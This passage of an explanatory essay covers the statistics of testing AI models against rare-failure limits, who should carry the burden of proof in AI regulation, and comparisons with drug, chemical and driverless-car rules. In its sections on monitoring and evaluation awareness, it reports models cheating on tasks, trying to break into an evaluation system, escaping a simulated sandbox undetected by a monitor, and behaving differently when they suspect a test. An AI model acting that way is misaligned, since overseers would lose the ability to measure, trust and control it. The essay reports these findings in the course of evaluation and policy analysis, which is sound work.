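The sequential method needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. But if the limit is 1 failure in 100,000 conversations, no sequential test at the 5% level can pass a model in fewer than about 300,000 conversations. This is because a model that fails at exactly that rate would get through any shorter run without a failure more than 5% of the time. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) also finds that sequential tests save time and samples, and notes that users must still decide what gap in performance is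 acceptable.

#### Testing many capabilities at once

A developer that tests a model for twenty dangerous capabilities has as many chances of a wrong result as one that retries a single test twenty times. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi apply two standard corrections for this. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of capabilities, which here lowers it from 5% to 0.25% and doubles the number of clean trials each test needs. The Simes correction is less strict because it considers the strength of all the results together.

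Whether a release gate needs a correction for multiple tests depends on its rule. If a model must pass all twenty tests, the gate needs no correction, because a model with one dangerous capability has at most a 5% chance of passing the test for that capability. The correction matters when a developer publishes twenty separate findings and readers treat each one as reliable.

#### Published results that prove too little

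When Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published evaluations, they found that several widely cited negative results were underpowered for the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. For example, if a model fails all 50 of its attempts at a dangerous task, the upper confidence bound on its success rate is about 6%. If the true rate were 5%, someone who made another 50 attempts would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. A developer can therefore accurately report "no successes in 50 attempts", but that result doesn't support a claim that the model can't do the task.

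### One failure in a billion

Levy and Perl's certification scheme, which has a public authority set δ and the developer check it, relies on a method called RoMA to do the checking. RoMA estimates how likely a small change to one input is to make a neural network give the wrong answer. For a photograph of a pedestrian, it works as follows:

1. Make many slightly altered copies of the photograph, for example with added glare or noise.
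2. Run the network on each copy and record how confident it is in the most likely wrong answer.
3. Check whether these scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), and if they don't, apply a mathematical transformation to make them fit.
4. Use the curve to calculate the probability that a score is high enough to cause an error.

A second method, gRoMA, repeats this for many photographs and averages the results. It then adds a margin of error using Hoeffding's inequality, a general formula for how far an average can be from the true value.

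In their example of an automatic braking system, Levy and Perl set δ at one in a billion and suggest that Hoeffding's inequality lets the developer calculate the sample size in advance for 99% confidence. They don't give the result of that calculation. To get the margin of error down to one in a billion, the developer would need

n = ln(100) / (2 × (10⁻⁹)²) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸ samples

At 1,000 photographs a second, collecting the samples that Hoeffding's inequality requires would take 73 million years. The zero-failure rule needs 4.6 billion samples for the same confidence, which would take 53 days. Hoeffding's inequality requires so many more because it allows for measurements that vary widely, whereas a count of very rare failures varies little. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the inequality is very conservative and could lead developers to abandon models that are safe enough.

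RoMA needs fewer altered copies because the normal curve lets the developer calculate the chance of errors that never occurred in the sample. The developer still needs as many photographs as Hoeffding's inequality requires, and could use fewer only with a further assumption about how the results vary from one photograph to another.

Even for a single photograph, the curve has to be accurate far beyond the data. On a normal curve, a probability of one in a billion corresponds to a score six standard deviations above the average, and a sample of 1,000 copies will rarely include a score more than about four above it. A Student's t distribution with ten degrees of freedom looks much like a normal curve but has somewhat fatter tails. If the scores follow that distribution, a score six standard deviations above the average occurs about once in 38,000 copies. The standard check for normality would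 usually miss the difference in a sample of a hundred copies.

Levy and Perl report encouraging accuracy for RoMA, but at much higher failure rates. In one comparison on a language model, RoMA estimated that the model would handle 94.44% of random typing errors correctly, and the exact figure was 94.61%. An error of 0.17 percentage points is excellent for that purpose, but it is 1.7 million times as large as a failure probability of one in a billion.

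The scores for typing errors often fail the normality check, in which case the method can't support a formal certificate. One of Levy and Perl's remedies is to narrow the range of inputs until the scores pass, and to state what the certificate leaves out. This is hard to reconcile with their demand that an authority fix the range in advance according to what the system will encounter, since people will make typing errors whether or not the scores are normally distributed.

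The braking example is a design with no measured result. It tests only altered copies of photographs that the network classifies correctly, so the calculation leaves out any pedestrian the system misses in an unaltered photograph. The limit is one failure in a billion hours, but RoMA measures failures per image, and there is no clear way to convert between the two.

#### Why testing alone can't show it

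Engineers recognised this problem in ordinary software long ago. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in 1993 that testing can't establish the failure rates that life-critical software is supposed to meet, because it would take far too long. At one failure in a billion hours, the zero-failure rule requires 4.6 billion hours of operation for 99% confidence, or about 525 years with 1,000 copies running day and night. (Test miles for driverless cars run into the same arithmetic.)

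Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year. They showed that if engineers know only that a system has run for a certain time without failing, they should give it roughly an even chance of running that long again without failing. A thousand failure-free hours therefore provide little assurance about the next thousand, and even less about the next billion.

Aviation regulators deal with this by overseeing how companies develop software as well as how they test it. The DO-178 standard requires developers to trace their work through every stage, and Levy and Perl explain that such certification relies on inspecting the code. Inspectors can't do the same for a neural network, whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of learned numbers that nobody can read like code. An authority that set a limit of one in a billion for an AI model would lack much of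 the evidence that makes the figure credible for aircraft.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

If evaluators can't run enough trials, they can try to extrapolate from a smaller test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), working mostly at Anthropic, developed a method for this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. It relies on the variation in a language model's answers to the same prompt. A prompt that gets a safe answer on one attempt may get a dangerous one in 1 of 1,000 attempts. Jones and colleagues call the chance of a dangerous answer the prompt's elicitation probability.

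Evaluators first estimate the elicitation probability of each prompt in a test set. They can do this by asking for many answers, or by calculating from the model's own output how likely it was to produce a particular dangerous sentence. Most of the risk usually comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities, so they convert each probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts that exceed a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. The evaluators fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it. They can then use a test of 1,000 prompts to forecast the score of the worst prompt among 100,000.

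Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of settings, forecasts for the single worst prompt were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. These forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some must have missed by far more than that.

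They compared their method with a simpler one, close to what RoMA does, that fits a normal curve to all the transformed scores. The simpler method performed much worse. It underestimated the worst prompt's risk 72% of the time, against 34% for their straight-line method. When forecasting how many prompts would exceed a given probability, it was off by an average of 3.3 to 4 orders of magnitude (a factor of at least 2,000), while their method was off by about 0.8 (a factor of six). The researchers could measure these errors because they had generated up to 100,000 prompts to check the forecasts against, but nobody has such a check for a probability of one in a billion.

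Accuracy to within a factor of ten is too coarse for the health assistant, though it is impressive for an event that never occurred in the test. If evaluators forecast one failure in 100,000 conversations, the true rate could be one in 10,000, the same as the current model's. They could allow for this by passing only models with a forecast below one in a million. But if 86% of forecasts were again within a factor of ten, up to 14% could still be too low by more than that, so the evaluators couldn't promise a 5% significance level. They would also need many graded answers to each prompt, because no single sentence's probability would reveal that the assistant is about to delay someone's care.

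Forecasts are more useful for deciding where to look. A developer could find the prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities and fix the problem before release, or keep making forecasts from real conversations afterwards, as Jones and colleagues suggest. The study didn't cover prompts unlike those in the test or attackers who adapt to the model, and its forecasts covered at most 1,000 times as many prompts as the researchers had tested.

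### Why a count of trials overstates the evidence

The zero-failure rule assumes that trials are independent and resemble real use, and that graders notice every failure. Language-model tests tend to violate all three assumptions, and most of the violations make a model look safer than it is.

Test writers often produce a large number of prompts by rewording a smaller number of scenarios. Suppose 300,000 test conversations consist of 3,000 medical scenarios in 100 versions each. If the assistant handles one version of a scenario well, it will probably handle the others well too, so they provide less new information. Statisticians estimate the effective number of trials as

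n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of versions and ρ is the correlation between results for the same scenario. With a correlation of only 0.1, the 300,000 conversations are worth about 27,500 independent ones. A clean run would then show a failure rate below roughly 1 in 9,000 instead of 1 in 100,000.

Evaluators often account for related trials by resampling whole groups of them, instead of single trials, to calculate the uncertainty. *PACE* (2026), a paper on protecting AI agents from attacks, does this when several attacks share a task. But resampling can't help when no trial has failed, because every new sample will also have no failures. The evaluators would have to count scenarios instead, or write more of them.

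#### Unfamiliar inputs and hostile users

A test also misses failures on inputs it doesn't include. If 1% of the health assistant's conversations concern something missing from the test, such as a new drug, and the assistant fails in one in 500 of those, they alone produce two failures per 100,000 conversations overall, which is twice the limit. Testing more conversations of the kinds already included would never reveal these failures. Even a trivial difference from a tested input can change how a model responds. Levy and Perl cite research in which leading models switched between refusing and complying with harmful requests at rates of 5% to 20% after minor changes in wording or format.

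People who want a model to fail choose their prompts deliberately. If one prompt in 10 million defeats a model's safeguards, a random test will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker only has to find it once and can then share it. Levy and Perl exclude such attacks from their certificate, so it would be little help in estimating the risk of deliberate misuse.

Skilled attackers working for the evaluators can provide better evidence than random prompts. In an invented example of Kaur's, a team would defeat an unsafe model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. If the team fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. A benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide equally strong evidence that a model fails once in 2,000 prompts rather than once in 1,000. But if the team would defeat an unsafe model 90% of the time and a safe one 85%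 of the time, five failed attempts would be weaker evidence than one by the first team. Evaluators therefore need to know how a team performs against models known to be safe, and few such models exist.

#### Missed failures and broken tests

If graders catch only a fraction s of the failures, a clean run of n conversations shows only that the true rate is below 3/(s × n). A test that needs 300,000 conversations with a perfect grader needs 600,000 with one that catches half the failures. False alarms are easier to deal with than missed failures. If an automatic grader flags 10 of 300,000 conversations, a person can check those 10, but nobody checks the other 299,990 for failures the grader missed.

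The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had this problem when it used an automatic monitor to look for models cheating on its tests. AISI refined the monitor several times and measured how many known examples of cheating it missed, but still described its counts as lower bounds. One of the tests was also accidentally impossible to solve. An impossible test can make any model look as if it lacks a dangerous capability, though in this case the model tried to break into AISI's evaluation system instead. *PACE* reports such faults separately and leaves a result out of its main table if more than 5% of the trials had technical problems.

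Missed failures may become more common as models improve. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems easy to monitor are weakening. In one experiment, models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can do, while a monitor checked their actions but not their written reasoning. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research. The researchers tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off, in the weakest of their sandboxes. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of the trials, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all trials.

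### Models that suspect a test

Some models behave differently when they think someone is testing them. In one of AISI's pre-release tests, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of trials (also reported by 凤凰网科技). That doesn't show that it behaved differently as a result. In its own audits, Anthropic looked for such an effect by examining the model's internal workings, and found that awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent Claude models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company gives almost no indication of how large the changes were or whether they made the model look safer.

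A small experiment with Claude Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with stronger safeguards, suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the model a programming task with a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated 34% of the time, and 7% of the time when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The experiment covered only one task, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

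If a model fails in 7% of trials when it recognises a test and 34% when it doesn't, a larger test that it recognises will only measure the 7% more precisely. The trials are no longer independent either. Kaur points out that a model may adopt a single strategy for the whole test once it infers that it is being evaluated. All the results would then depend on that one decision, so adding trials would provide little further evidence.

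Tests can also overstate how badly a model behaves in real use. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was under evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for improved its results substantially, and giving it a false purpose made them substantially worse. This may help explain the result for Fable 5.2, since the added sentence told the model that the benchmark measured behaviour.

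A gate would wrongly block a model that failed because it misunderstood the tests, so evaluators shouldn't assume that every model behaves worse in use than in tests and demand a stricter result. They need to measure the difference, as Hsu and Arnesen have begun to do at OpenAI. The health assistant's developer could run the successor on recorded conversations, which contain fewer signs of a test than invented ones.

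But the developer can't fully measure the difference for a new model before release, because there is no real use to compare with. It could use an estimate from the previous model, although peralice's experiment suggests this would be risky. The same added sentence had reduced cheating only from 57% to 53% in Fable 5.1, the previous version.

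## Who carries the burden of proof

Suppose the limit is one failure in 10,000 conversations, and a model gets through 10,000 test conversations without a failure. By the zero-failure rule, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3 in 10,000, which is above the limit. If the developer has to prove that the model is under the limit, this test is not enough, and the model stays off the market. If a regulator has to prove that the model is over the limit, the developer can release it, because a model that never fails would have produced the same results.

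The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive, and here it matters more than the limit. If the developer had to prove that the failure rate is below the limit, the regulator would have to triple the limit to approve this model. If the regulator had to prove that the rate is above the limit, the model would be approved even with a limit of one in a billion, because a test without failures can never prove that a failure rate is too high.

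The table shows how many failures would prove each side's case at 95% confidence, with the limit still at one in 10,000.

| Test conversations | Proves the model is under the limit | Proves it is over the limit | Proves neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | impossible | 4 or more failures | 0 to 3 |
| 100,000 | 4 or fewer | 16 or more | 5 to 15 |
| 1 million | 83 or fewer | 118 or more | 84 to 117 |

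With a million test conversations, who carries the burden of proof determines the outcome only when the measured failure rate is within about 17% of the limit. With 10,000, it determines the outcome for almost any reasonably good model. The burden therefore matters most for failures too rare to test for properly, including the catastrophic ones.

The burden of proof also affects how much testing a developer wants to do. A developer that must prove safety has to pay for a large test, while one that can wait for the regulator to prove danger is better off with a small test or none. If a model fails three times as often as the limit allows, a test of 10,000 conversations has only about a 35% chance of proving that the model exceeds the limit, while a test of 100,000 will almost always prove it.

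The standard of proof, or how strong the evidence must be, also matters. Both sides lost in the example because each needed 95% confidence. US civil courts usually decide for whichever side is more likely to be right. If evaluators had initially treated every possible failure rate as equally likely, there would be a 63% chance after the clean run that the model is under the limit. The developer would then win under the civil standard, no matter who carried the burden.

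### Drugs and chemicals

US drug law has tried both defaults, allowing sales unless the regulator objects and barring them until it approves. Under a 1938 law, companies had to send the FDA evidence that a drug was safe, but they could start selling it after 60 days if the agency didn't object. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, kept the drug off the market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period each time. In other countries, thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children.

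In 1962, Congress changed the law to require companies to provide "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that a drug worked, and to get FDA approval before selling it. If the FDA did nothing, the drug stayed off the market.

The FDA also applied the new standard to drugs it had allowed onto the market since 1938. By 1984 it had reviewed 3,443 products and found 1,051 of them ineffective. Companies had been selling these drugs for years because nobody had to prove that they worked.

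Chemicals law took the opposite approach. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let about 62,000 chemicals already in use stay on the market. To restrict one, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to show that it posed an "unreasonable risk" and choose the least burdensome remedy. To make a company test a chemical, the EPA generally first had to show that it might be dangerous or that people were heavily exposed to it, which was hard without test data.

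In 1989, after ten years of work, the EPA banned most uses of asbestos, which everyone agreed could kill. A federal court overturned most of the ban in 1991, partly because the EPA hadn't shown, as the law required, that milder measures would be inadequate. The agency restricted almost no existing chemicals under that part of the law for the next 25 years. In 2016, Congress removed the requirement to choose the least burdensome measure. It also required the EPA to decide whether each new chemical was safe before a company could start making it. Previously, a company could go ahead if the agency hadn't acted within 90 days.

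The EU's chemicals law, REACH, took effect in 2007 on the principle of "no data, no market". A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it and supply safety data, with more data required at larger volumes. But authorities that want to restrict a substance must usually show that it poses an unacceptable risk, although companies need special permission to use some of the most hazardous substances.

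Lawyers call these two duties the burden of production (who must supply evidence) and the burden of persuasion (who loses if the evidence is inconclusive). REACH places the burden of production on companies and leaves much of the burden of persuasion with the authorities. A law on AI could likewise require the developer to run the tests and the regulator to show that the results are bad enough to block the model.

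### The benzene case

In 1978 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the limit on benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene was known to cause leukaemia at high exposures, but there was little direct evidence about its effects at 10 parts per million. OSHA reasoned that no level of a carcinogen was known to be safe, so the limit should be as low as industry could feasibly achieve.

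The Supreme Court struck down the new limit in 1980. In an opinion joined by three other justices, Justice Stevens wrote that OSHA first had to show that the old limit more likely than not left workers facing a "significant risk". As examples, he said that a one in a billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly wouldn't be significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one in a thousand chance of death from regularly breathing petrol vapour to be significant.

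These two figures differ by a factor of a million, and most of the dispute over acceptable risk concerns figures between them. Stevens let OSHA choose a figure within that range. He also allowed it to use cautious assumptions, as long as reputable scientific opinion supported them, and to err on the side of overprotecting workers.

Four justices dissented. Justice Marshall argued that when science can't yet measure a risk, making the agency prove that the risk is significant leaves workers to bear the consequences of the uncertainty.

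OSHA adopted the limit of 1 part per million again in 1987. By then it estimated that a working lifetime at 10 parts per million would cause about 95 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers, far above Stevens's example of a significant risk. The burden of proof delayed the limit by nine years but didn't change it. The ruling's one clear benefit was that it pushed OSHA to estimate risks in numbers instead of treating every carcinogen as unsafe.

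### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The developer or operator has to write it, and so carries the burden of proof. Britain adopted safety cases for offshore oil after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Operators must now persuade a regulator that they have identified and controlled the main dangers on an installation.

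A safety case for the health assistant might start with the claim that its successor fails in fewer than one in 100,000 conversations. This depends on at least four further claims:

- The successor met the limit in the test.
- The test conversations resemble real ones.
- The graders caught nearly all the failures.
- The successor behaves in use as it did in the test.

If the four claims are independent and each has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is only 81%. Writing them down lets a reviewer challenge the weakest one. A developer that reports only a failure count asks the reviewer to accept the other three claims without argument.

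In 2024, Joshua Clymer and colleagues described four kinds of argument that a model won't cause a catastrophe. A developer can argue that the model isn't capable of causing one, that outside controls would stop it, that it is trustworthy enough not to try, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. The first is the easiest to test, but it stops holding as models become more capable, so developers will increasingly have to rely on the others, which are harder to check.

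A safety case is also only as reliable as the person reviewing it. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft that had a safety case caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed the danger that probably caused the fire. An AI developer that has already decided to release a model could easily make the same mistake.

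### When a developer can't rule out a capability

In May 2025 Anthropic accepted the burden of proof on whether Claude Opus 4 needed stricter safeguards. Its policy required them for models that crossed its threshold for help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic hadn't established that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but it couldn't clearly rule this out the way it had for every earlier model. It therefore applied the safeguards, which included automatic filters for dangerous biological and chemical questions and better protection against theft of the model.

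OpenAI used the same rule in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated the agent as though it could. In February 2026 it did the same for the hacking abilities of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model.

This rule prevents a developer from treating weak evidence, such as 50 failed attempts at a dangerous task, as reassuring. A developer that has to rule out a 5% success rate must either run more trials or apply the safeguards.

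It was easy for the companies to be cautious because the consequences were mild. When a developer applies filters to a model that didn't need them, some scientists get unhelpful refusals, but everyone else can use the model as before. If the rule had required the companies to withhold the models altogether, they would have had a much stronger incentive to conclude that the capability was absent. They also still judged for themselves whether their safeguards were good enough.

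### The 2026 bills in Congress

US law doesn't currently require a developer to prove that a frontier model is safe before releasing it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious proposals that were before Congress at the start of December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they place the burden of proof quite differently.

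Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the original FRONTIER Act on July 23, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, says this version allowed the government to suspend a model's development or deployment. The July text (U.S. House of Representatives, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026) didn't count a risk as catastrophic if it came from information publicly available elsewhere in much the same form. Trahan's revised bill, which Obernolte hasn't formally backed, relies on independent organisations to evaluate models and sets no binding federal safety standards. Without a standard to meet, a developer has little to prove, so in practice the government would probably have to make the case against a model.

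Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the closest of the three to the 1962 drug law. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, so they couldn't release one until the regulator was satisfied. Schiff announced the bill on December 3, in a release carried by Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach.

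The SAFE AI Act is only a discussion draft, which Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy published on December 2. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and government evaluators inside the companies would test them before any deployment, including internal use. The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a press release from Jacobs's office, Maloy argues that companies should show that they have "done their homework" before the public widely uses their systems.

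Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. Until then, the government would mainly have an emergency power to stop models that pose what Jacobs calls "a serious and immediate danger". The government would have to show danger at first, and developers would have to meet a standard only later.

#### Anthropic's draft

The fourth text is a confidential draft that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers, not a bill before Congress. Politico published it on October 16. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the Commerce Department could block a model only by showing that the risk was foreseeable, imminent and as severe as California's law requires (over $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured). The risk would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model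 escaping its developer's control.

Commerce would have to make this case to a federal court. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or to the independent evaluators. The court would also have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft doesn't require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

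This burden is heavier than the one in the benzene case, where the justices let OSHA rely on cautious assumptions and didn't require the danger to be imminent. Proving that a danger is "imminent" could be especially hard for biological weapons, since an attacker might need years to turn a model's advice into a weapon.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the draft bill in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs protection against abuse, so courts should apply a meaningful standard. He wanted courts to be able to act quickly in an emergency, as they can with urgent workplace or chemical dangers, and agreed that "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used". He promised to revise the draft's wording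 on state laws and to keep discussing the power to block models.

Mowshowitz replies that workplace and chemical dangers are ordinary, whereas a mistake with frontier AI could be permanent. He adds that even workplace law allows a court to issue a temporary order without first notifying the employer. He wants the government to take down a dangerous model before arguing about it.

The fear of abuse is reasonable, and Hashim himself describes Anthropic as a company that "a capricious executive branch" has targeted. But a court could guard against abuse without a standard this demanding, for example by reviewing an order within days.

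The table compares the four texts.

| Proposal | What the developer must do before release | When the government could block a model | Likely result if the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft | Have a registered evaluator check its models | After showing a court a foreseeable, imminent catastrophic risk | Release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Undergo independent evaluation, with no binding federal standard | If it is dangerous | Probably release |
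| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Meet government standards, after about 18 months | If it seems unacceptably dangerous | Release at first, then whatever the standards say |
| MONITOR Act | Get approval | By withholding approval | No release |

None of these is close to becoming law. Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of those bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will have to be reintroduced in the next one.

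### The trouble with proving safety

The main argument against making developers prove safety is that they sometimes can't. No feasible test can show that a model fails less than once in a billion hours, or that no attacker will ever find a way around its safeguards. A law that required such proof would ban frontier models without anyone openly deciding to do so. Drug law avoids this problem by requiring substantial evidence instead of certainty and letting the FDA weigh a drug's risks against its benefits.

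Even an achievable standard can keep good products off the market. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that US companies had introduced about 40 new drugs a year before the 1962 law and only 16 a year after it. He attributed most of the fall to the law. Critics answered that drug development had also slowed in other countries, and some of the missing drugs presumably would not have worked.

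Requiring proof also tends to favour established companies. At $1 per conversation, a test with no failures for a limit of one in 100,000 costs $300,000 whether an assistant has ten million users or a thousand. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by asking less of small developers. The July version of the FRONTIER Act scaled its requirements to the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A small company's model could still be dangerous, so it would make more sense to scale the requirements to the model's capabilities and number of users.

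Finally, someone has to examine the proof. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that one proposed gate would be effective only if the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, had enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. An overworked regulator with the power to withhold approval will either delay good models or approve bad ones without much scrutiny. The Institute suggests that, with only about five frontier developers to assess, the government could do the work faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors.

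### The trouble with proving danger

If the government has to prove that a model is dangerous, its best evidence may be harm the model has already caused. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, accepted this point in 2024 even as he vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. His veto message said that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" (quoted in California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025). A regulator can learn from the first cases of an ordinary failure and prevent later ones, but may not get that chance after a catastrophe.

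The developer also holds most of the evidence, including the model, the test results and the records of how people use it. In September 2026, a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) complained to Senate leaders that neither the public nor lawmakers had "any meaningful insight" into what the most advanced models can do. Mowshowitz argues that under Anthropic's draft, an evaluator chosen by the developer would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the company. For the same reason, Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, wants the law to require independent monitors within AI companies.

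Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that in September, Senate negotiators were also considering a legal duty of care for AI companies. Such a duty gives developers a reason to be careful, but people who sue for a breach usually have to prove that the company was careless and that this caused their injury. A user whose heart attack went untreated for a day might never learn that the health assistant had handled similar conversations badly.

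The burden of proof should usually fall on whoever can most easily get the missing evidence, which for AI is nearly always the developer. The argument for this is strongest when the harm would be irreversible and a feasible test could settle the question. When no such test exists, assigning the burden effectively determines whether the technology is allowed at all, and a legislature should make that decision openly.

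### Burdens that shift

A law can also move the burden from one side to the other once a certain condition is met. Under California's Proposition 65, which voters approved in 1986, the state must first justify listing a chemical as causing cancer. A business that exposes people to a listed chemical must then warn them unless it can show that the exposure poses "no significant risk", which the state defines as no more than one extra case of cancer per 100,000 people exposed over a lifetime.

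Businesses that carry the burden of proof want to know exactly what they have to prove. This gave them a reason to want official exposure limits, and California set limits for hundreds of chemicals. The drawback is that businesses put warnings on almost everything, because a warning costs much less than proof. In 2018 a judge ruled that coffee sellers hadn't met their burden of proof for acrylamide, a chemical that forms when coffee beans are roasted. California exempted coffee the following year.

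A gate for the health assistant could use a similar trigger. The evaluators would first run 100,000 conversations, and the developer would have to run a full test only if they found two or more failures. If the limit is one failure in 100,000 conversations, a successor as bad as the current model would set off the trigger more than 99.9% of the time. A model that failed half as often as the limit allows would set it off about 9% of the time, so most good models would skip the full test. But a model that failed three times as often as the limit allows would not set it off about 20% of the time, which would be far too often if the failure were catastrophic.

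For dangerous capabilities, the trigger could be a warning score on a test, set well below the level that would cause serious concern. A developer could deploy a model that scored below it. If the model scored above it, the developer would have to show either that the model lacked the capability or that the safeguards were sufficient. Anthropic and OpenAI already do something like this voluntarily, but a law would let someone else decide whether they had succeeded.

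The burden can also depend on how long an order lasts. Under US workplace law, a court can issue an order restraining an imminent danger without first notifying the employer, but that order can last no more than five days. Suppose pausing a model costs $1 million a day, and leaving a dangerous model in service does $100 million of harm a day. A pause is then worthwhile if the chance that the model is dangerous is above 1%. A court that required danger to be more likely than not would set the threshold at 50%, which is 50 times too high.

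To limit abuse, the law could allow a pause of a few days on reasonable suspicion and require the government to meet a higher standard of proof to extend it. The developer would have to hand over its test results during the pause. If it refused, the court could assume that the results were unfavourable, as courts already can when a party to a lawsuit withholds evidence.

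## Checking the limit after release: driverless cars

Once a system is in use, its failures show whether it meets its limit. For driverless cars, this evidence is unusually good. US operators must tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, about every crash in which someone is allegedly hurt or an airbag opens. They also know how many miles their cars have driven. The health assistant's developer would have no comparable count of failures, because a user whose care was delayed may never report it.

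### Which human driver?

People usually state the limit for a driverless car as a comparison with a human driver, but some people drive much more safely than others. Waymo, the robotaxi company, puts the human average at 3.77 injury crashes per million miles on the kinds of streets its cars use. This average includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones.

Suppose impaired drivers cover 5% of the miles and have 30% of the crashes (both figures are invented). Everyone else then has about 2.8 crashes per million miles. A driverless car with 3 crashes per million miles would make the roads safer if it replaced drivers at random, but a sober driver who switched to it would have a slightly higher risk of crashing.

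The argument for using the average driver as the standard is that delaying release until cars are safer would also lead to deaths. Waymo cites a modelling study by the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, which found that releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. That argument is about total harm, but a careful driver or a pedestrian may care more about their own risk.

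A sober-driver standard is also hard to apply, because nobody records how many miles drunk drivers cover. Waymo compares its software with a model of an unimpaired, attentive driver in collision-avoidance tests, but it has no crash rate for such drivers on real roads. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re used a different strict benchmark, drivers of the newest cars. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars. The choice of benchmark made little difference for Waymo, but a fleet only slightly safer than average could fail the stricter one.

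### The UK's "careful and competent" driver

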